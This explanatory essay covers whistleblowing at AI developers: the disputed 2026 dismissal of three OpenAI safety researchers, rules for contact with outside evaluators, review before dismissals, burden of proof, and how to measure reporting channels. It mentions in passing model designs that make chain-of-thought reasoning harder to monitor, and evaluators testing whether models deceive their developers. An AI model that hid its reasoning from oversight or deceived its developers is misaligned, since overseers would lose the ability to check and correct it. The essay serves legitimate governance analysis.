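In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Before joining or rejoining the company, they helped write a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason longer while writing down less. The three raised concerns inside OpenAI about such designs.

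The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the less readable designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Greenblatt was also working on the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face hack, for which Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

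On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security team called in the three researchers, among others. The team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

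CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a thorough investigation found breaches of its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI told reporters that each of the three researchers had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It said Signal was not an approved tool, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns, and a research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons.

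The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts and interviews. They say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, that they were not The Information's source, and that the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They also say OpenAI never told them in writing which information they had mishandled.

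Each gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said OpenAI's reason was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit leading the inquiry. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the reason he was given was his contact with outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

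Wang said she was dismissed over her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it nearly a year earlier. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so outsiders have no specific reason for her dismissal.

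The researchers' account has weak points too. In their letter, they concede that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an inquiry, so they may have broken a rule while believing they were following the company's norms. Korbak called disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is a plausible reason to use them, but the messages that might have cleared the senders no longer exist.

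Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, to explain what the three had shared and with whom, and to answer by 13 November. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

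### Other disputed departures

OpenAI had dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak in April 2024. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Here, too, the company and the employee disagreed about whether the document was sensitive.

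In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and that the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody could prove that this was retaliation. An outsider would also struggle to rule retaliation out.

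Jacob Coxon chose to resign from Anthropic days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face hack. He left with a widely shared warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance that their products would wipe out humanity. He stood by the warning in later testimony covered by CBS News, which calls him a whistleblower.

Someone who resigns publicly avoids the question of why they lost their job, and they can warn about the whole field without revealing any company's secrets. The data scientist with the contaminated test can't easily do what Coxon did, because publishing the 2.1% figure would disclose confidential information. Resigning would also remove the person best able to explain the new result to the product director.

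### Why outsiders cannot tell retaliation from discipline

The staff most likely to speak up about safety often work with outside evaluators, so they handle more sensitive information, talk to more outsiders and have more chances to break a rule than their colleagues. Safety staff could therefore lose their jobs more often even at a company that never retaliates. But a hostile manager can also retaliate by investigating only the people who object, because a search of almost anybody's messages can turn up a real breach.

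The best evidence of retaliation is usually how the company treated others who did the same thing. Suppose the invented company finds that 40 employees used disappearing messages for work, and that eight of them had openly opposed a launch. It dismisses three of the 40, all opponents. If it had picked three at random, the chance of all three being opponents would have been about 0.6%. That looks like retaliation, but the figure is much weaker evidence if the investigation began with a leaked document that only the opponents had seen. An outsider knows about the three dismissals, but not how many employees used disappearing messages, how many of those opposed the launch, or that a document leaked.

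Both sides also have reasons to say little. The company may be protecting secrets, the privacy of other staff or its position in a lawsuit, and the former employee may still be under a confidentiality agreement. When they argue in public, people mostly believe the side they already trusted.

Motives can also be mixed. A manager who is tired of the data scientist's objections may be pleased to discover a copied file, but might have overlooked the same file on a friend's laptop. Punishing the data scientist would then be retaliation, even though the breach is real.

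### Giving secrecy its due

Developers have good reasons to keep secrets. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. Some people who raise concerns want more secrecy, including other OpenAI employees who had warned for years that lax controls could let foreign governments obtain the company's technology.

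In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR's staff now have nearly the same access as Anthropic's employees, but even they may not see the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models. OpenAI had suspected a leak of the same kind of information, and it was reasonable for the company to investigate.

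Sometimes the concern is about a secret. If a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to read, nobody can explain the risk fully without describing the design. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that evaluators and developers get into disputes over such information for this reason. A developer that keeps its architecture from outside evaluators should therefore let someone with no stake in the design, such as a technical adviser to the board's safety committee, hear concerns about it in full.

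### Rules on contact with outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have different defaults for what staff may discuss with outside evaluators. Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architecture. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November 2026. At least one of them, Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

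OpenAI's default makes leaks easier to prevent, and an employee on the list knows exactly where they stand. But it removes the reason for someone who fears their own managers to approach an evaluator. Anthropic's default is better for the data scientist, who can check the contaminated test against a short list of forbidden topics. It also depends more on the judgement of junior staff, so the list has to use specific terms like "model architecture" rather than vague ones like "sensitive information".

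According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the evaluator Apollo may not publish information from talks with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a sensible compromise, because one employee's remark may be wrong but can still help the evaluator decide where to look.

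Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Employees who disagree with their company about what they may tell an evaluator need a similar route.

METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately. These interviews protect privacy better when the evaluator chooses the interviewees and talks to many of them. If a data scientist with concerns had to ask for a meeting, the request would reveal who they were.

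A one-page rule for staff could contain the following:

- The names of the outside organisations and the people there whom staff may contact.
- The topics that are closed, each with an example.
- The approved messaging tool, how long it keeps messages, and whether staff may ever use another one.
- The person who answers doubtful cases, with a deadline of one working day, because an evaluator may be on site for less than a week.
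- A promise that nobody will face discipline for sharing something that this person approved in writing.

Such a rule would have plainly allowed or plainly forbidden Korbak's use of Signal. It also helps the company, because an employee who ignores a clear instruction can't reasonably say they had to guess.

### Reasons and review before a dismissal

A company that dismisses someone over sensitive information should give them a written statement of the rule they broke, what they did, when they did it and the evidence for it. The statement can identify a secret document by its date and file number. Lawyers may object because the statement could come up in court, but that also keeps the company from changing its explanation later.

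The employee should get the statement before the decision is final, with a few days to reply. If OpenAI had done this with Wang, it would have had to say whether its reason was the email access or something else, and she could have responded to that reason.

When the person has raised a concern or worked with outside evaluators in the past year, somebody outside their management chain should also review the case. The reviewer needs answers to these questions:

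- Did the investigation start from evidence about a leak or from the person's opinions?
- Who else did the same thing, and what happened to them?
- Was the rule in writing at the time, and had any manager approved the conduct?
- Did anyone whom the person had criticised take part in the decision?

The person who reviews a dismissal must be able to see the secret material and stop the dismissal. An internal lawyer who reports to the chief executive would not be independent enough if the concern was about the chief executive. A retired judge or an employment lawyer with a security clearance would be better, especially if the board appoints them for a fixed term before any case arises.

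During a review before a dismissal, the company can protect its secrets by cutting off the person's access on the first day, while paying them until it decides. For someone who earns $500,000 a year, a ten-day review costs about $19,000 in pay. An employee who expects to be dismissed could raise a concern just to get the review, but they would gain only two weeks' pay, and dated evidence from before the concern would quickly resolve the case.

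Independent review would give the board an answer from someone who had seen both sides, something neither the public nor Congress had in the October case. It would not prevent every unfair dismissal, because the company would still collect the evidence.

### Who has to prove what

In court, the result often depends on who has to prove why the employee was dismissed. Suppose a data scientist reports a contaminated test, loses their job two months later over a copied file, and sues. The judge thinks it 65% likely that the company would have dismissed them for the file anyway. The data scientist loses if they have to prove that they would have kept their job without the report.

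In California, the employee has to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employer that could show only a 65% likelihood of this would probably lose. SB 53 takes the same approach to reports made under it. The EU directive also requires the employer to justify the harm once the employee has shown that they made a report and then suffered harm.

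Shifting the burden of proof to the employer suits these cases because the employer has the records showing which other employees copied files and how it treated them. An honest company can usually produce that evidence, but the shift will sometimes protect an employee who deserved dismissal, particularly if managers kept poor records.

None of this applies unless the law protects the report, which may be a problem for the three OpenAI researchers. Their jobs probably made them covered employees under SB 53, and they raised their concerns with people inside the company who had authority to act. They would still have to show that they had reasonable cause to see a danger of catastrophe in the new designs. SB 53 does not list METR or Greenblatt as recipients of protected reports, so that protection would not cover contact with them. If the company proved that it would have dismissed the researchers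 for that contact alone, the shifted burden of proof would not protect them.

A company can offer more than the law requires. Its contracts could give anyone who reports a concern in good faith the benefit of the shifted burden of proof, both in the internal review and in any later dispute, even if the danger is neither illegal nor catastrophic. The data scientist with the contaminated test would then have the protection that California now reserves for reports of lawbreaking and catastrophe. The company would have to keep careful records of why it disciplines people, including those who have never raised a concern, so that it could compare cases.

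## Checking whether the system works

A company can have several reporting channels, fair ratings and independent reviews of dismissals, and still never hear about the next contaminated test. The system's worst failures leave no record because they are concerns that staff never report. Interviews can explain why staff stay silent, but managers also need figures they can compare from year to year.

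Suppose a company of 600 people received 12 reports last year, three of them anonymous. Each of the usual measures could be read as encouraging or worrying.

| Measure | Last year | Encouraging reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | 2 | Little goes wrong | Staff don't know or trust the channels |
| Share sent anonymously | 25% | Most people will give their name | Frightened people sent nothing |
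| Average time to an answer | 12.5 days | The handlers are quick | One urgent concern waited for months |
| Reports that changed a decision | 4 of 12 | Managers listen | Staff report only what they can prove |
| Named reporters who left within a year | 2 of 9 | They found better jobs | Managers pushed them out |
| Staff who saw a serious concern and did not report it | Up to 23% | A colleague or manager had already dealt with it | They were afraid or saw no point |

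An average response time of 12.5 days could come from eleven answers that took five days each and one that took 95. The median would be five days and would not reflect the slow answer. A more useful figure is the share of concerns that were answered before the decision they were about.

A fall in anonymous reports may show that trust is growing, according to *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, a Transparency International guide (Nowers and Terracol, 2025). But suppose a company receives nine named and three anonymous reports one year, then nine named and one anonymous the next. The anonymous share drops from 25% to 10%, although no more people have given their names and two fewer have reported. The company should therefore track the number of anonymous reports as well as the share. Nowers and Terracol also suggest recording how handlers learned an anonymous sender's identity. Senders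 volunteering their names is better evidence of trust than a falling share, while a leaked name means the channel has failed.

The share of reports that changed a decision depends on who counts them. A handler can record "we will bear this in mind" as a success, so the company should count only changes it can point to, such as a new launch date, an extra test or a limit on use. Nowers and Terracol would count corrected weaknesses even when the investigation found no wrongdoing, which suits AI companies because most safety concerns involve no wrongdoing. Someone who took no part in the decisions can re-examine the rejected reports six months later, when the product's real failure rate is known, to learn whether the rejections were right.

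Two departures among nine named reporters is a rate of 22%. If 10% of all staff leave each year, at least two of any nine would leave by chance about 23% of the time. If the pattern continued for three years, six of 27 reporters would have left, and chance alone would produce at least that many departures only about 5% of the time. Three years is too long to wait when people may be losing their jobs, so somebody outside the reporters' management chain should call them. Nowers and Terracol recommend asking people who complained of retaliation about their experience when the case closes, and again after six months or a year. They also suggest asking everyone who reports whether they would recommend the channel to a colleague. The calls can also uncover treatment that personnel files don't record, such as being left out of meetings.

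### Whether more reports mean more trouble

A rise in reports can mean that more is going wrong or that more people trust the channel. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, asked which explanation fits American companies better. Their study, which AIWI cites to AI developers, covers nearly two million reports from NAVEX, a seller of hotlines and case-handling software. They could see each report's type, whether the sender was anonymous, how often managers opened it and how long the review took, but not what the sender wrote. They compared report volumes with later government fines and major lawsuits, using regressions to allow for other differences between firms.

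Firms with more reports faced fewer lawsuits and fines, which suggests that reports don't mainly reflect trouble. The effect sizes come from an earlier version of the study, which the two researchers summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). A firm that used its system one standard deviation more than another, a sizeable difference, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlement costs the next year, and 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years. For a firm that would otherwise face 26 lawsuits, a 3.9% reduction is about one lawsuit. Firms with busier systems also did not have more employees reporting to regulators.

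The study can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Firms that used their systems more also tended to be older, more profitable and better governed. A regression can only adjust for measured differences, and good management is hard to measure. Stubben and Welch conclude that more reports indicate that management is trying to deal with problems early. That is plausible, but an average across 1,000 firms doesn't explain why one firm's reports doubled after a reorganisation.

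Few of the reports resembled a concern about a model. Nearly 55% were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 15.7% about business integrity, 8.1% about workplace safety and 0.7% about accounting. A manager who knowingly kept the 0.4% figure in a launch document might belong under business integrity, which includes falsified records. An honest doubt about a failure rate fits no obvious category. An AI company should therefore be careful about applying the lawsuit figures to safety concerns.

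The study is most useful as an argument against treating few reports as a success. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, Stubben and Welch say compliance officers told them that many leadership teams aimed for zero reports. They point out that a company can easily reach that goal by not telling staff about the system. NAVEX profits when companies want more reports, but this argument doesn't depend on NAVEX's data.

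### From 150 witnesses to 12 reports

The 600-person company can't interpret its 12 reports without knowing how many concerns staff could have reported. It surveys its staff, and 25% say they saw a serious concern in the past year. That is close to a real figure. Corporate Compliance Insights' *84% of Leaders Expect Effects From AI Regulation Over Next Year* (2026) describes a survey by the law firm Outten & Golden in which 22% of more than 1,000 Americans had witnessed unethical or illegal conduct at work. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, because a model can be dangerous without anyone acting unethically or illegally.

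A quarter of 600 is 150 people, and there were 12 reports, so about 8% of what they saw seems to have been reported. The company has to check what the 150 people saw and what the 12 reports cover before telling the board that 92% of concerns went unreported.

Several of the 150 people may have seen the same problem, as six people saw the contaminated test. If each concern had five witnesses, the 150 people saw only 30 concerns in total. Twelve reports about 12 different concerns would then mean that 40% of concerns were reported. To estimate the number of concerns, the survey can ask how many people knew about the problem, including the respondent. The company then counts someone who answers "five" as a fifth of a concern and a sole witness as a whole one, and adds these up.

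Many concerns also never enter the count because a line manager fixes the problem. Suppose 70 of the 150 told a manager who fixed it, and 12 others sent the reports. The remaining 68 people, or 45%, either kept quiet or told someone who did nothing, and the company needs to understand their reasons. It should also pool the reports from all its channels. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three for staff, and a count from the anonymous one alone would miss anything raised in the other two.

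The type of concern also matters. If the survey asked only about AI systems, but seven of the 12 reports were about personnel matters, as the proportions in Stubben and Welch's data would suggest, only five reports are about concerns the survey covered, which is 3% of 150. The same 12 reports could therefore mean that 3% or 40% of concerns were reported, and the company can find out which by reading the reports and adding two questions to the survey.

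Some staff won't reply, which adds more uncertainty. If 360 people answered and 90 of them had seen something, the true number of witnesses could be from 90 to 330, and the 12 reports would equal 4% to 13% of that number.

Small numbers can also mislead when the company compares years. Suppose it receives 18 reports the following year, a 50% increase. If 30 reports fell at random across two identical years, the split would be at least as uneven as 12 and 18 about 36% of the time. The anonymous share is unstable too, because one person's decision to sign a report or not moves it by about eight percentage points. If the company breaks 12 reports down by department, every figure depends on one or two people. A company of this size should usually give more weight to a change in the survey, which combines hundreds of answers, than to a change in the number of reports.

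### Sending test reports

A company can find out whether a channel works by sending it test inquiries. In the field study *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) sent four invented inquiries to each of nearly 250 firms. Each inquiry described possible misconduct and asked the firm what to do. Two were about manipulated accounts and bribery, and two were about harassment and discrimination.

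One firm in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. Once an inquiry got through, more than 90% of the firms answered promptly, so companies seem to ignore their hotlines less than is commonly suspected. But 13% discouraged anonymity, and firms with signs of weak internal controls were more likely to do so. Some firms with such signs also answered the bribery inquiry by saying it was fine to go ahead, without asking for more information. Soltes could see the replies but not what the firms did afterwards, so the prompt replies don't prove that the firms investigated competently.

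An AI company can do the same on a smaller scale. The chair of the board's safety committee or an outside auditor sends a message claiming, for example, that the prompts in a certain safety test also appear in a certain training dataset. The sender knows this is false, and picks a product that is far from launch so the test doesn't delay a release. The message accuses no one. Handlers know that tests happen, but not when.

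The tester then checks whether an acknowledgement arrived the next working day, how the handler rated the concern and whether the risk owner received it with its meaning unchanged. The tester can also see whether anybody tried to identify the sender. With a real reporter, the company might learn of such an attempt only after the harm was done.

One successful test is weak evidence that the channel works. If the channel loses one report in five, a single test would still succeed 80% of the time, and ten tests would all succeed about 11% of the time. Ten tests a year would nearly double the workload of handlers who receive 12 real reports a year, so quarterly tests are more realistic. They will reveal a dead link sooner than a subtle weakness. The company must leave test reports out of its statistics. Tests also can't show whether a frightened employee would use the channel, because the tester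 has nothing to fear.

### Outside audits

An outside auditor can take a sample of real concerns and compare each employee's first message with what the risk owner read. This would show how often managers soften a warning, and the company could use its own figure instead of the 40% estimate from research on status reports.

For each serious incident in the past year, the auditor should also check whether anybody knew about the flaw beforehand and, if so, where the warning stopped. Soltes quotes a forensic audit manager at the security company ADT, who found during one investigation that staff had called the hotline about the same theft scheme more than seven times over two years. The scheme cost ADT over $100,000, and the manager thought a proper investigation of the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000. The hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year, so its report volume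 would have looked healthy.

An auditor who works backwards from incidents can find concerns that nobody reported, which don't appear in any count of reports, but only about risks that caused harm. If one accepted risk in 50 leads to an incident, the auditor will see very few of the warnings that got lost.

When someone takes a concern to a regulator or a newspaper after raising it internally, the company can learn from the case by finding out what answer they got before they gave up on the internal channel. AIWI reviewed six AI whistleblowing cases in which the person's name is public, and in all six the person had tried internal channels first. These cases became public because the people went outside the company, so they don't show how often internal channels fail.

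The board should appoint the auditor for a fixed term, like the person who reviews dismissals. Reporters should decide whether the auditor learns their names. AIWI offers to help companies find suitable auditors for free. In its December 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to check compliance through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier company to make such a commitment, but Anthropic did not specify what it would measure or who would do the reviews.

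### Publishing the results

Staff who think speaking up is futile need to see what happened to other people's concerns. Nowers and Terracol recommend that companies publish a report every year, update staff more often than that, and admit failures openly. They also suggest short case studies in a "you said, we did" format.

These case studies can identify people, as the wording of an anonymous report can. Nowers and Terracol suggest giving small numbers as ranges, such as "1–3", and generalising the details of cases. The 600-person company could publish its total of 12 but should not break it down by team. It could announce that it now compares every safety test with the training data, without mentioning the report that led to the change.

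Publishing statistics is already common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which found that 54% published figures on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

### What outside ratings measure

Outsiders who want to compare AI companies have to rely mainly on documents. AIWI sorts companies into levels of openness. At Level 0, a company says it has a whistleblowing policy and gives a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy in full. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number and outcomes of reports, retaliation complaints and the share of reporters who have left the company. In December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were at Level 1, and no company was at Level 2.

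AIWI stresses that the levels don't measure quality. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation, while one that treats its staff well and publishes nothing would stay at the lowest level. The levels are still useful to job applicants, who can't judge a policy without reading it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in its July edition, using evidence up to 3 June. Three of the four indicators under governance and accountability concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. Seven experts chose their own weights and gave each company a single grade for the whole category, so the grade also reflects matters such as ownership structure. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud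 a D-. xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The track record indicator comes closest to measuring practice, and it can change the verdict on a company. The institute judged Meta's policy to be of reasonable quality but undermined by the company's conduct, including its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. The institute's evidence for the previous edition covers Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta policy director. A British member of parliament said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order not to disparage Meta. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

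That evidence came from press reports, lawsuits and leaks. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai, but an outsider would see the same thing whether a company had no problems or its staff were afraid to talk. The record also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI got its C in July, before it dismissed three safety researchers in October, and the next panel will have to judge that dispute without the evidence OpenAI has kept private.

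*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, rated 12 written safety frameworks on 65 criteria, one of which, in the part on risk culture, covers speaking up. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The researchers warn that companies may not do what their documents commit them to, and that the scores reflect whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company could raise its score by adding a paragraph about a hotline that doesn't work. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

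Soltes's method would give outsiders a better measure, at least for companies whose hotlines accept messages from the public. An independent organisation could send each developer the same few inquiries every year and publish which channels worked and how long the answers took. It would still need the developer's figures or an auditor to learn how the developer treats its own staff.

No frontier AI company had published statistics on the use and outcomes of its whistleblowing channel when AIWI reviewed them in December 2025, and apparently none has since. Anthropic came closest when it informally shared information on the use of its channel during a review of its safety policy with METR. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Karl Koch of AIWI wanted to see whether Anthropic's new policy would commit it to publishing these statistics.

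Large developers should already have most of the numbers from the quarterly briefings that SB 53 requires them to give their boards, and a yearly total would reveal no model design or trade secret. The obstacle to publishing is probably how the numbers would look, since the first company to announce 40 safety reports in a year will seem more dangerous than rivals that announce nothing, even if the only difference is that its staff are less afraid to report concerns. If several developers published at the same time, using the same definitions and the same survey question about concerns that staff saw but did not raise, none would have to go first.
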